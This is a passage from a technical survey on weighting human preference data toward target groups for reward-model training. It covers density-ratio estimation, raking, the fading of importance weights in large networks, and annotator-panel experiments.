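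People don't disagree about the labels in these experiments, such as whether a bird is a water bird, and the weights mainly stop the model from relying on the background. The researchers also retrained only the last layer, with a penalty on large coefficients, because weights may have little lasting effect on a whole deep network. The results support tuning group weights when a group is small, but they don't show how large the gains would be for preferences.

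### Weighting toward a changed language model

Flattening can be strong enough to remove most of the weighting. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) weighted preference data toward a changed language model instead of a group of people. A reward model learns from responses written by the original language model. As reinforcement learning changes that model, its responses look less like those in the data, and the reward model becomes less accurate. The language model then keeps getting higher rewards without writing better responses.

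Collecting new human judgments would solve this but is expensive. The researchers instead retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the changed model would be likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the original language model and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is covariate shift, since the responses change but people's preferences between them don't. The developer also knows both models' probabilities, so it can calculate their ratio exactly. But each probability is a product over all the tokens in a response, so the ratio can be extremely large or small. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1 and a ratio of $e^{-100}$ into about 0.9.

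Their main experiments also used relative weights, with 10% of the changed model's distribution in the denominator. This caps the ratio at 10 before flattening, so no weight could exceed about 1.002. Very unlikely responses could still lose a tenth or more of their weight. If half the comparisons had a weight of 0.9 and the rest had a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the actual one. The same exponent would turn a group weight of 20 into 1.003, which is practically no weighting.

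The method still beat standard training on both tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chat requests. A large reward model, rather than people, labeled the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows the percentage of the time that the reward model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Task and model | Standard training | After one weighted retraining | After two |
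|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

However, the method changes more than the weights. Standard training uses a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence penalty to keep the language model close to the original model. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they made the current language model the new reference for this penalty, which lets the language model move further from the original. They also reset the value function, the part of the training algorithm that predicts how much reward to expect.

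They tested these changes separately on summaries with Pythia 1B. Standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and resetting the value function raised it only to 60.0%. Changing the KL reference while keeping the first reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one weighted retraining and 71.7% after two, so the new reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method did.

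That leaves 4.2 points that could come from the weights, or 1.1 after a single retraining, and the weights' actual contribution may be smaller. The researchers never retrained the reward model with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from retraining itself or from combining the reset with the new reference. Each result also comes from a single run. In another set of single runs, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 without relative weights gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. There is no trend, and neighboring settings differ by up to 4.3 points, about as much as the remaining gain. An exponent of 0.03 turns a ratio of $e^{100}$ into about 20, so the weights at that setting were far from equal. If the weights caused the improvement, changing their strength this much should have had a clearer effect.

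The best evidence that the weights themselves help comes from a small simulation that did not flatten them. Each action was a point on a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the whole reward function. Retraining it with the full weights made it more accurate near the points the current policy chose. The policy came close to the best possible reward after three rounds, while standard training stalled. To test whether nearly equal weights help in language models, researchers would need to repeat the main experiments with the same retraining schedule and exactly equal weights.

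## Estimating the weights

The examples so far took the target and data shares as given. In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights, and the method depends on what the developer knows about the target. A census may give the size of every group, or only separate totals for age and for education. For some groups, the developer has only text that members have written.

### Known group sizes

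If the developer knows each group's share of the target and the data include each annotator's group, the developer can compute the weight $q_g/p_g$ just by counting. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. They sort people into cells, such as women over 65 in one region, and assign a weight to each cell. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the method to annotators by copying their judgments rather than weighting them.

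The number of cells grows quickly as attributes are added. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, sorted a million synthetic Korean profiles into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and none was empty. A pool of 1,500 annotators would average about seven people per cell. Seven attributes with four categories each would make 16,384 cells, so most would contain no annotators, and weighting cannot correct for that.

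The weights also depend on which population the developer takes as the target. Song and Hong found that subgroup shares in their dataset differed from those in the April 2026 resident register by at most 1.81 percentage points, and from those in the 2024 census of Korean nationals by at most 0.56 points. Unlike the census, the register includes citizens who live abroad.

For a chatbot, the right target population is often its users, who may differ from the public much more than two official counts differ from each other. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI, warns that weighting its sample to match all adults would add bias by making the sample resemble people who don't use AI. Its target for industry is each sector's share of employment multiplied by that sector's rate of AI use.

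### Raking to separate totals

Often the developer knows how many people in the target are over 65 and how many have no degree, but not how many fall into both groups. Raking needs only these separate totals, called margins. *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009) describes the procedure, which scales the weights to match the first margin, then the second, and repeats until both fit.

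Suppose a pool has 1,000 annotators, of whom 100 are over 65 and 380 have no degree. In the target population, 200 of every 1,000 people are over 65 and 600 have no degree. The first iteration starts by doubling the weights of the older annotators and multiplying those of the younger ones by 800/900. People without a degree then have 360 of the total weight of 1,000, so the second half of the iteration multiplies their weights by 600/360 and those of graduates by 400/640.

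| Annotators | Start | After matching age | After matching education | Final total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no degree | 360 | 320 | 533 | 518 |
| Under 65, degree | 540 | 480 | 300 | 282 |
| Over 65, no degree | 20 | 40 | 67 | 82 |
| Over 65, degree | 80 | 160 | 100 | 118 |
| *All over 65 (target 200)* | 100 | 200 | 167 | 200 |
| *All without a degree (target 600)* | 380 | 360 | 600 | 600 |

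Matching the education totals moves the age totals away from their targets, so the procedure repeats. Here three iterations bring every total within 0.1 of its target. Battaglia and colleagues report that 3 to 10 iterations are usually enough.

Raking preserves the sample's association between age and education, even if it differs from the population's. Only 20% of the older annotators in this pool have no degree. If 75% of older people in the population have none, older annotators without a degree should have a total weight of 150, but raking gives them 82. Both margins are correct, yet graduates supply most of the older group's weight. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) likewise warns that raking simulated survey panels cannot replace missing evidence about how attributes combine. Where a census publishes age by education,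 Battaglia and colleagues recommend raking on the combined table if the sample is large enough.

They also suggest considering merging any category with less than about 2% of the sample, because small categories slow the procedure and can produce very uneven weights. PRISM's 31 Muslim participants are just above that threshold, and its five Hindu participants are far below it. A developer who wants to fit one of these groups can't merge it with another, so the usual advice doesn't work for the groups that most need weighting. Instead of raking, Sana and colleagues base their weights on each annotator's chance of selection in a lottery for a representative citizens' panel.

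Neither method corrects differences between annotators and other people in the same cell. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias.

### Density ratios from samples of text

Suppose the developer has no population totals but does have $m$ prompts written by members of the target group, as well as the $n$ prompts in the preference data. The weight for a prompt $u$ is the density ratio $q(u)/p(u)$. A common way to estimate it is to mix the two sets and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let $T=1$ for prompts from the target. By Bayes' rule,

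$$P(T=1 \mid u) = \frac{m\,q(u)}{m\,q(u) + n\,p(u)}$$

Dividing by $P(T=0 \mid u)$ cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{q(u)}{p(u)} = \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{P(T=1 \mid u)}{P(T=0 \mid u)}$$

The weight is therefore the classifier's odds times the ratio of sample sizes. With 10,000 prompts in the data and 2,000 from the target, a prompt with a one-sixth probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 1, and one with a probability of one half gets a weight of 5. Dockès and colleagues explain that this is easier than estimating $p$ and $q$ separately, because the classifier predicts a single yes-or-no variable instead of modeling all the features. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) applies the method to sound recordings, training the classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent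 its inputs.

Like any weights that depend only on the prompt, these can't correct for disagreement between the target group and the annotators.

Three other methods estimate the ratio without a classifier. Kernel mean matching, which Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, proposed, chooses weights that make the average features of the data equal those of the target. If $\phi(u)$ is the list of features and $u'_j$ are the target prompts, it minimizes

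$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\phi(u_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(u'_j) \right\rVert^2$$

while keeping each weight between 0 and a cap $B$ and the average weight close to 1. Matching a finite number of averages need not give the true ratio, as Kimura and Hino note, so the method uses a kernel, which in effect compares infinitely many features. The drawback is slow convergence when the true ratio can be large. In the error bound that Huang and colleagues prove, 10,000 examples with a maximum ratio of 20 count for as much as 25 examples with a maximum ratio of 1.

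The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) comes from Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*. It models the ratio as a function $\hat w(u)$, a sum of bell-shaped curves centered on target prompts. It then minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target to the reweighted data. The only part of that divergence that depends on $\hat w$ is the average of $\log \hat w$ over the target, so KLIEP maximizes

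$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \hat w(u'_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(u_i) = 1$$

Without the constraint, making every weight larger would improve KLIEP's score. Because KLIEP produces a weight function, the developer can choose the width of the curves by checking the score on target prompts held out from fitting. Kernel mean matching gives weights only for the prompts in the data, so it doesn't allow this check.

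Least-squares importance fitting minimizes the average squared difference between the estimated and true ratios. The true ratio is unknown, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, show that it drops out. Multiplying the ratio $q/p$ by $p$ leaves $q$, so

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big] = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\hat w^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\hat w\big] + \text{constant}$$

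The developer can estimate both remaining averages from the two samples. The simpler version of the method only requires solving a system of linear equations, so it is faster than KLIEP. Kanamori and colleagues found it about as accurate as the best alternatives.

Sugiyama and colleagues compared several estimators on nine benchmark datasets, each with 100 training examples. The table shows the test error of a model trained with the estimated weights, divided by the error without weights.

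| How the weights were estimated | Average | Range over the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Kernel mean matching, best kernel width shown | 0.98 | 0.86–1.12 |
| Kernel mean matching, worst kernel width shown | 1.20 | 0.87–1.95 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 | 0.92–1.30 |
| Two densities estimated separately | 1.07 | 0.87–1.22 |

Only KLIEP, the researchers' own method, helped on every dataset, and its average gain was 6%. A badly chosen kernel width nearly doubled the error on one dataset. *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011) later showed that such methods are special cases of one general procedure and differ in how they measure error, so the choice of method may matter less than these figures suggest.

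Language model researchers now use that procedure to estimate a different ratio, between the probabilities of responses. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) estimates how much more likely a response is among the chosen ones than under the reference model. It estimates this ratio directly because, with text, errors in two separate estimates accumulate. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) fits its ratio with the classifier's logistic loss because that loss is simple, and *TokenRatio* (2026) matches ratios token by token. All three methods train a language model on preferences, so they don't give a developer weights for a group.

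### Why the weights collapse on text

The benchmark datasets had at most 21 features, whereas the embedding of a prompt can have thousands. With that many features, small differences between the two samples add up. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, and the target's average on each is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the data's. With equal numbers of prompts from both sides, a classifier is right 52% of the time if it uses one feature and 94% of the time if it uses all of them.

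That accuracy means the weights will work poorly. The next table is based on exact weights for 10,000 comparisons at different levels of accuracy, under the same kind of normal distributions.

| Accuracy of the best classifier | Share of total weight on the top 100 comparisons | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 7,700 |
| 70% | 10% | 3,300 |
| 80% | 26% | 590 |
| 90% | 59% | 14 |
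| 95% | 83% | below 1 |
| 99% | 99% | below 1 |

The last column divides 10,000 by the second moment of the weights. Kish's formula would usually give a higher number in the bottom rows, because an actual sample is likely to miss the largest weights. Dockès and colleagues point out that, in general, a classifier trained to distinguish two samples performs at chance when they match, and that high accuracy means they overlap little.

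Small errors in the classifier's probabilities can cause large errors in the weights. With 10,000 source prompts and 2,000 target prompts, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 495 to 4,995, although both probabilities lead to the same classification. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call the extreme form of this problem a density chasm, where the classifier is almost perfectly accurate but its ratios are badly wrong. They observed it when the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In a one-dimensional, one-parameter example, 10,000 samples still gave an estimate far from the truth, and increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

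Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is a chain of intermediate datasets that gradually turns one sample into the other. They estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbors and multiply the results. Neighboring datasets are harder to tell apart, which makes each estimate better. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each ratio is estimated from its own intermediate data but has to be accurate on other data. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but saw no harm from it in their experiments.

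This dispute matters little for reweighting, because better estimates of the ratio can't make up for a lack of overlap in the data. In the normal example, a divergence of 20 nats corresponds to a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time, but even the exact weights are already useless when the classifier is right 95% of the time.

### What the remedies give up

The most effective remedy is to estimate the ratio from fewer features. A classifier can separate a retirement forum from chatbot logs by greetings and signatures alone, but weights based on those would add noise without improving the reward's fit to the group. Dockès and colleagues advise leaving out features that predict which sample an example came from but are unrelated to the outcome, and Maia Polo and Vicente's noise-column experiments support this advice. A developer could sort all prompts into the 22 topics that Kirk and colleagues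 used for PRISM and post-stratify by topic, though this would not correct for differences within a topic.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to choose the features. The method first learns a short representation that predicts the labels, then estimates the ratio in that representation and trains a weighted model. The bound on its error shrinks much faster with sample size when there are fewer features. For functions with about two bounded derivatives, halving the bound's main term takes about 23 times as much data with 5 features, but $2^{52}$ times as much with 100. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants over six datasets.

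The guarantee requires the representation to keep everything in the input that affects the label. With preference data, there is a serious risk of violating this requirement because the majority supplies most of the labels. A network that learns what predicts the majority's choices may discard features that only the minority cares about. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this lost information in their general bound, but a developer with few minority labels would find it hard to measure.

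The classifier method depends on calibration, which adjusts the classifier's outputs so that nine in ten prompts given a probability of 0.9 come from the target. But calibration requires setting aside some target text, and it is least reliable where the weights are largest. To tell a probability of 0.99 from 0.999, the developer needs several hundred held-out prompts with scores that high, because only one in 100 comes from the preference data in the first case and one in 1,000 in the second.

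A large classifier can memorize its training prompts and assign those from the preference data near-zero probabilities of belonging to the target sample, which makes their weights nearly zero too. Cross-fitting prevents this by dividing the prompts into, say, five parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Each classifier then has a fifth less data, and the weights may differ slightly in scale from part to part. Cross-fitting doesn't help if the two samples really are easy to separate.

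The developer can also estimate a relative ratio, which limits how large the weights can get but introduces some bias. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this approach.

### Guessing who belongs to the group

When the data don't record group membership, a developer may try to infer it from what annotators write. Suppose the group makes up 5% of a pool of 10,000 annotators, and a detector flags 80% of the group's members (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). The detector flags 400 of the 500 members, but also 475 of the 9,500 other annotators. Only 46% of the 875 flagged annotators belong to the group, so most of the extra weight on flagged annotators goes to people outside it.

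The table shows the consequences for the running example, in which 80% of the group and 20% of everyone else prefer the first response. Each annotator makes one comparison.

| Weights | True members' share of total weight | Estimated share preferring the first response |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 0.23 |
| Flagged annotators count for half | 23% | 0.34 |
| Proportional to the probability of membership, given the flag | 37% | 0.42 |
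| Flagged annotators only | 46% | 0.47 |
| True members only | 100% | 0.80 |

Even if the developer discards everyone the detector didn't flag, the reward model still ranks the group's preferred response second. A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even if it flagged every member, they would be only 51% of those flagged. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would increase their share to 81%. The share would also be higher if the group were larger. If it made up 20% of the pool, members would be 80% of the people the original detector flags.

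A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the estimate. Members make up 46% of flagged annotators and about 1% of unflagged ones, and flagged annotators prefer the first response 47% of the time, compared with 21% for unflagged ones. These figures give two equations, and solving them recovers the 80% rate at which members prefer the first response. The estimate is only about as precise as one from 112 known members, although the pool contains 500. The correction also gives unflagged annotators a negative weight. This is harmless in a simple average, but when training a large reward model, the loss could fall without limit as the model gets those annotators' comparisons wrong.

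The correction also assumes that people the detector misclassifies have the same preferences as the rest of their true group. This is doubtful when the detector works from text, because younger people who write like pensioners may also share some of their preferences, and the pensioners it misses may be the least typical. To check this assumption and measure the detector's error rates, the developer needs some annotators whose group membership is on record.

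Asking people directly is usually better, but privacy rules limit it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and political opinions, and explicit consent is one of the main exceptions. Some annotators will refuse to answer. If 4.3% do, Battaglia and colleagues would put them in a separate category with 4.3% of the target and reduce the other categories' shares so that the total is still 100%. The developer then doesn't have to guess anyone's group, though group members who refuse may have different preferences from those who answer.

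## Whether weights change what a large network learns

Even exact weights are useful only if they change the trained model. A weight determines how much one error counts relative to another, but an overparameterized network, which has more parameters than training examples, can often fit every example, leaving no errors to trade off. Several researchers have concluded that importance weights do little in such networks. This is true of networks trained for a long time, but the problem is probably much smaller for reward models, which are usually trained on each comparison only once or twice.

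### Why the effect fades

Training data are separable if some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly. For a reward model, this means ranking every pair as its annotator did. Write $m$ for an example's margin, which in a reward model is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. When $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins. A weight $w$ changes the loss to

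$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin, which matters when margins are around 2 but hardly matters when they are around 50.

A toy problem with two points per class shows the whole process. Put the positive class at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the negative class at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and give each positive point a weight of 10. A linear classifier with score $a x_1 + c x_2 + b$ starts with all three parameters at zero and learns by gradient descent, in very small steps, on the summed loss $w e^{-m}$. By symmetry $c$ stays at zero, so both positive points have margin $a+b$ and both negative points have margin $a-b$. Solving for these gives

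$$a + b = \log(1 + 40t), \qquad a - b = \log(1 + 4t)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The boundary between the classes is the vertical line at $x_1 = -b/a$.

| Training time $t$ | Gradient from a positive point relative to a negative one | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 1.02 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 1.002 | −0.16 |
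| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | −0.07 |

Without weights, the boundary is always at 0, which is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest points on either side. With weights, it starts close to the negative points and moves very slowly back toward 0. It moves back because the heavily weighted points reach a large margin sooner, which shrinks their gradients until they are no larger than those of the other points. A developer couldn't detect this movement from training accuracy, because every boundary in the table classifies all four points correctly.

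*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for the same limit. Weighting a point by 10 is equivalent to including it ten times. Copies don't change which points are nearest to the boundary, so they don't change the maximum-margin solution.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, for 1,000 epochs (full passes through the data). They compared 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and trained the network from nine random starting points with each weighting.

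Early in training, the share of test images that the network labeled as dogs depended strongly on the weights, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. An enormous change in the weights therefore had about as little effect as a new random start, although the comparison slightly favors the weighted models because each one's label was a majority vote over its nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.

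Other parts of the experiment show what preserves the effect:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of it. The penalty stops the margins from growing without limit.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not restore it, since it doesn't penalize large parameters.
- Discarding examples from one class changed the predictions, while weighting the loss to counteract that imbalance did not balance them again.
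- Flipping 5% of the labels made little difference, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too.

Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT on this kind of task for 3 or 4. Stopping early therefore preserves much of the weights' effect, but pretraining alone doesn't prevent that effect from eventually fading.

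*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that L2 regularization restored the effect of importance weighting only when the training data were balanced. Regularization may therefore not restore it when the group being upweighted is a small share of the data.

### The theory that followed

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear models on separable data, the distance between the learned direction and the maximum-margin one is at most proportional to

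$$\frac{\log n + D + M}{\gamma \log t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is the largest achievable margin, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $D$ is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how far the weights are from the ones that would speed up training most. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change how fast the model approaches the limit but not the limit itself. The boundary in the toy problem moved slowly because of the $\log t$.

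Xu and colleagues' result for data that are not separable is more encouraging for preference tuning. They split such data into a separable part and a remainder, and proved that the weights permanently determine the solution on the remainder. The running example is an extreme case, because people disagree about a single pair and no reward can agree with everyone's ranking. The best reward gap matches the weighted share of votes, however long training lasts.

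Whether a real dataset has this protection depends on how many people judged each pair. Where Community Alignment's annotators disagreed about the same responses, one reward function can't fit all of their choices. In PRISM, people rarely judged the same pair, so a large enough network could memorize nearly every judgment.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more features than examples. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination fits all the examples exactly, so every weighting that reaches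 zero error ends at the same model. The researchers confirmed this by training a model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one.

Zhai and colleagues also showed that, with regularization, weights can change what a wide network learns only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. For wide networks with squared loss, if the training error still falls below $\epsilon$, the reweighted model's predictions differ from the unweighted model's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the six-image experiment, all the methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1 but different solutions with a penalty of 10. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes extremely wide networks and no early stopping, but note that in earlier comparisons on real applications, even early stopping did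 not make reweighting significantly better than ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. Multiplying $e^{-m}$ by 10 only shifts the margin by a constant, which isn't true of a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as $1/m$. They therefore replaced the logistic loss with a polynomial one at large margins. In the toy problem with a loss of $1/m$, the boundary settles at −0.37, and the heavier points end up with a margin $10^{1/3}$ (about 2.2) times that of the others.

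Because of the cube root, a developer needs larger weights than usual. For a related problem with many features and one class $\tau$ times as common as the other, Wang and colleagues proved that weights of about $\tau^3$ give a low error, whereas the ordinary importance weight is $\tau$. They then trained image classifiers to fit every training example. One task had ten cats for each dog, and the other had four groups of celebrity photos, the smallest with only 33 photos. Weights had little effect with the usual loss. Classifiers trained with the weighted polynomial loss were more accurate on both tasks, by up to 9 percentage points.

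A polynomial loss has a drawback for reward models, because reward gaps would no longer correspond to the choice probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.

### Does this apply to preference tuning?

A reward model with billions of parameters could memorize a few thousand comparisons if it trained on them long enough. On the first pass, though, it hasn't seen any of the comparisons before, so the average weighted gradient is the gradient of the loss on the target distribution, by the identity that defines importance weights. The effect of the weights can fade only over repeated passes. Noisy labels offer only limited protection against this fading unless several people have judged the same pair, because a network can memorize noise too.

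Driss and colleagues ran the closest direct test on reward models, learning a weight for each comparison from a small set of target examples. Weighting 155,577 general comparisons toward science, mathematics and coding reduced the test loss on those subjects from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little about the target. They then reused comparison weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one epoch each, and these weights did better than equal weights at every size.

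Some of those weights could fall to zero, which deletes the comparison, and the theorems on fading don't cover that case. But a second version, which calculated weights from the text and kept every weight above zero, also improved on equal weights at all three sizes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weights can change what a large reward model learns in a single pass.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM data from seven countries to fine-tune an existing reward model for each country. It compared equal weights with weights that reduced or increased the influence of choices the existing model disagreed with. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

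| Weights on disagreements with the existing model | All test pairs | Pairs treated as specific to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Equal | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Increased | 56.6 | 46.7 |

The weights clearly changed the model, improving it on country-specific pairs but lowering its overall accuracy. These weights depend on which response the annotator preferred, so they push the reward in a chosen direction more directly than group weights do.

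*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) weighted comparisons in DPO to correct for changes in the language model during training. When regularization was weak, the weights kept the tuned model much closer to its starting point over two epochs of training on summaries. The paper compares this effect to early stopping.

None of these experiments used fixed group weights, and no published study appears to track the effect of such weights over successive epochs in a reward model or in DPO. A suitable test would train the same model with and without group weights for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, and measure its accuracy on new comparisons from the small group each time. Until someone runs this test, a small effect in a preference experiment, such as the effect of Sana and colleagues' soft panel weights, is not evidence that the influence of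 weights fades with training, because mild weights should have little effect in any model.

### Keeping the weights effective

The simplest precaution is to train for one or two epochs and choose the stopping point by the weighted loss on held-out comparisons. Wang and colleagues selected models by weighted validation accuracy and found that early stopping improved the results of weighting with both losses. A developer should also check the training accuracy. People often disagree about such comparisons, so a model that ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly has probably memorized them.

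Another option is to freeze the network and retrain only its last layer, as Holstege and colleagues did. This leaves far fewer parameters to fit. According to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), last-layer retraining works because ordinary training already produces features that suffice for minority groups. But the evidence comes from tasks where people agree on the correct labels. With preference data, training on the majority's choices can discard features that matter only to the minority, so it may be safer to freeze the pretrained language model before any reward training.

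Last-layer retraining can still be overparameterized when data are scarce. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied two classes of normally distributed data with squared loss. If the rarer class has share $p$ and there are $\delta$ features per example, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

$$\frac{1-p}{p} + \left(\frac{1-p}{p} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2p - \delta}$$

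The first term is the usual ratio, which is 19 with 500 minority examples among 10,000. The full formula gives a weight of 21 with 100 features and 37 with 500. With 1,000 or more features, no finite weight equalizes the errors. A layer with 4,096 features would far exceed that limit, though many of the features may be redundant. In two image tasks, Stromberg and colleagues found that two or three combinations of features captured 99% of the variation.

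This result is consistent with the earlier finding that the best weight is often below the full ratio. Equalizing error rates between classes is a different goal from minimizing average error on a target, and it can require weights that add a lot of variance.

A developer can also resample the data instead of weighting the loss. Discarding majority comparisons until the groups are equal in size removes points that would otherwise determine the boundary, so the effect lasts even if the network memorizes the remaining data. Wang and colleagues found this a strong baseline. But it would reduce 500 minority and 9,500 majority comparisons to 1,000 in total, whereas weighting the two groups equally gives an effective sample size of 1,900. Stromberg and colleagues found that well-chosen weights beat discarding data when the model can't separate the classes. Discarding therefore makes most sense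 for a model that will be trained until it memorizes its data.

The groups used in last-layer retraining may not need to be exactly equal in size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the balanced data with a less balanced mix of the same total size. Worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or improved across four methods and two image datasets.

Drawing minority comparisons more often may lead the model to memorize them. If half of 10,000 draws come from the 500 minority comparisons, the model trains on each one about 10 times in what is nominally one epoch, while a weighted loss would use each one only once.

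Stronger regularization works in principle, but Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a weight then depends on the size of the penalty, and the theory of importance weighting gives no rule for choosing that size. DPO has a setting, $\beta$, that *GAW-PO* (2026) describes as controlling how strongly training keeps the model near its reference. In its tests, standard DPO did best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02 and much worse at lower values. However, $\beta$ only rescales the margin inside the logistic loss. On separable comparisons the loss still has no finite minimum, so a larger $\beta$ can't replace early stopping or an explicit penalty.

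## Experiments that reweight annotators

Few researchers have reweighted real annotators by group. Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), by Sana and colleagues, is the experiment closest to the weighting described so far. To make PRISM's participants resemble US adults, they tried both weighting everyone and training only on a small representative panel. Training on the panel worked much better, although the two methods have the same expected training objective.

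### A lottery for annotators

Sana and colleagues borrowed their method from citizens' assemblies, whose organizers choose members by lot but use quotas to keep the assembly representative. The researchers set quotas on seven attributes for a panel of 145 people. Many sets of PRISM participants meet such quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm gives each possible panel a probability, so that the person least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on.

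For the hard panel, the researchers drew one panel from this lottery and trained only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. For the soft panel, they kept all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people and weighted each person by $\pi_i$, that person's chance of being on a panel. In both cases they averaged the loss over each person's comparisons. If $L_i$ is the average loss for person $i$, $S$ is the panel drawn and $k$ is its size, the two objectives are

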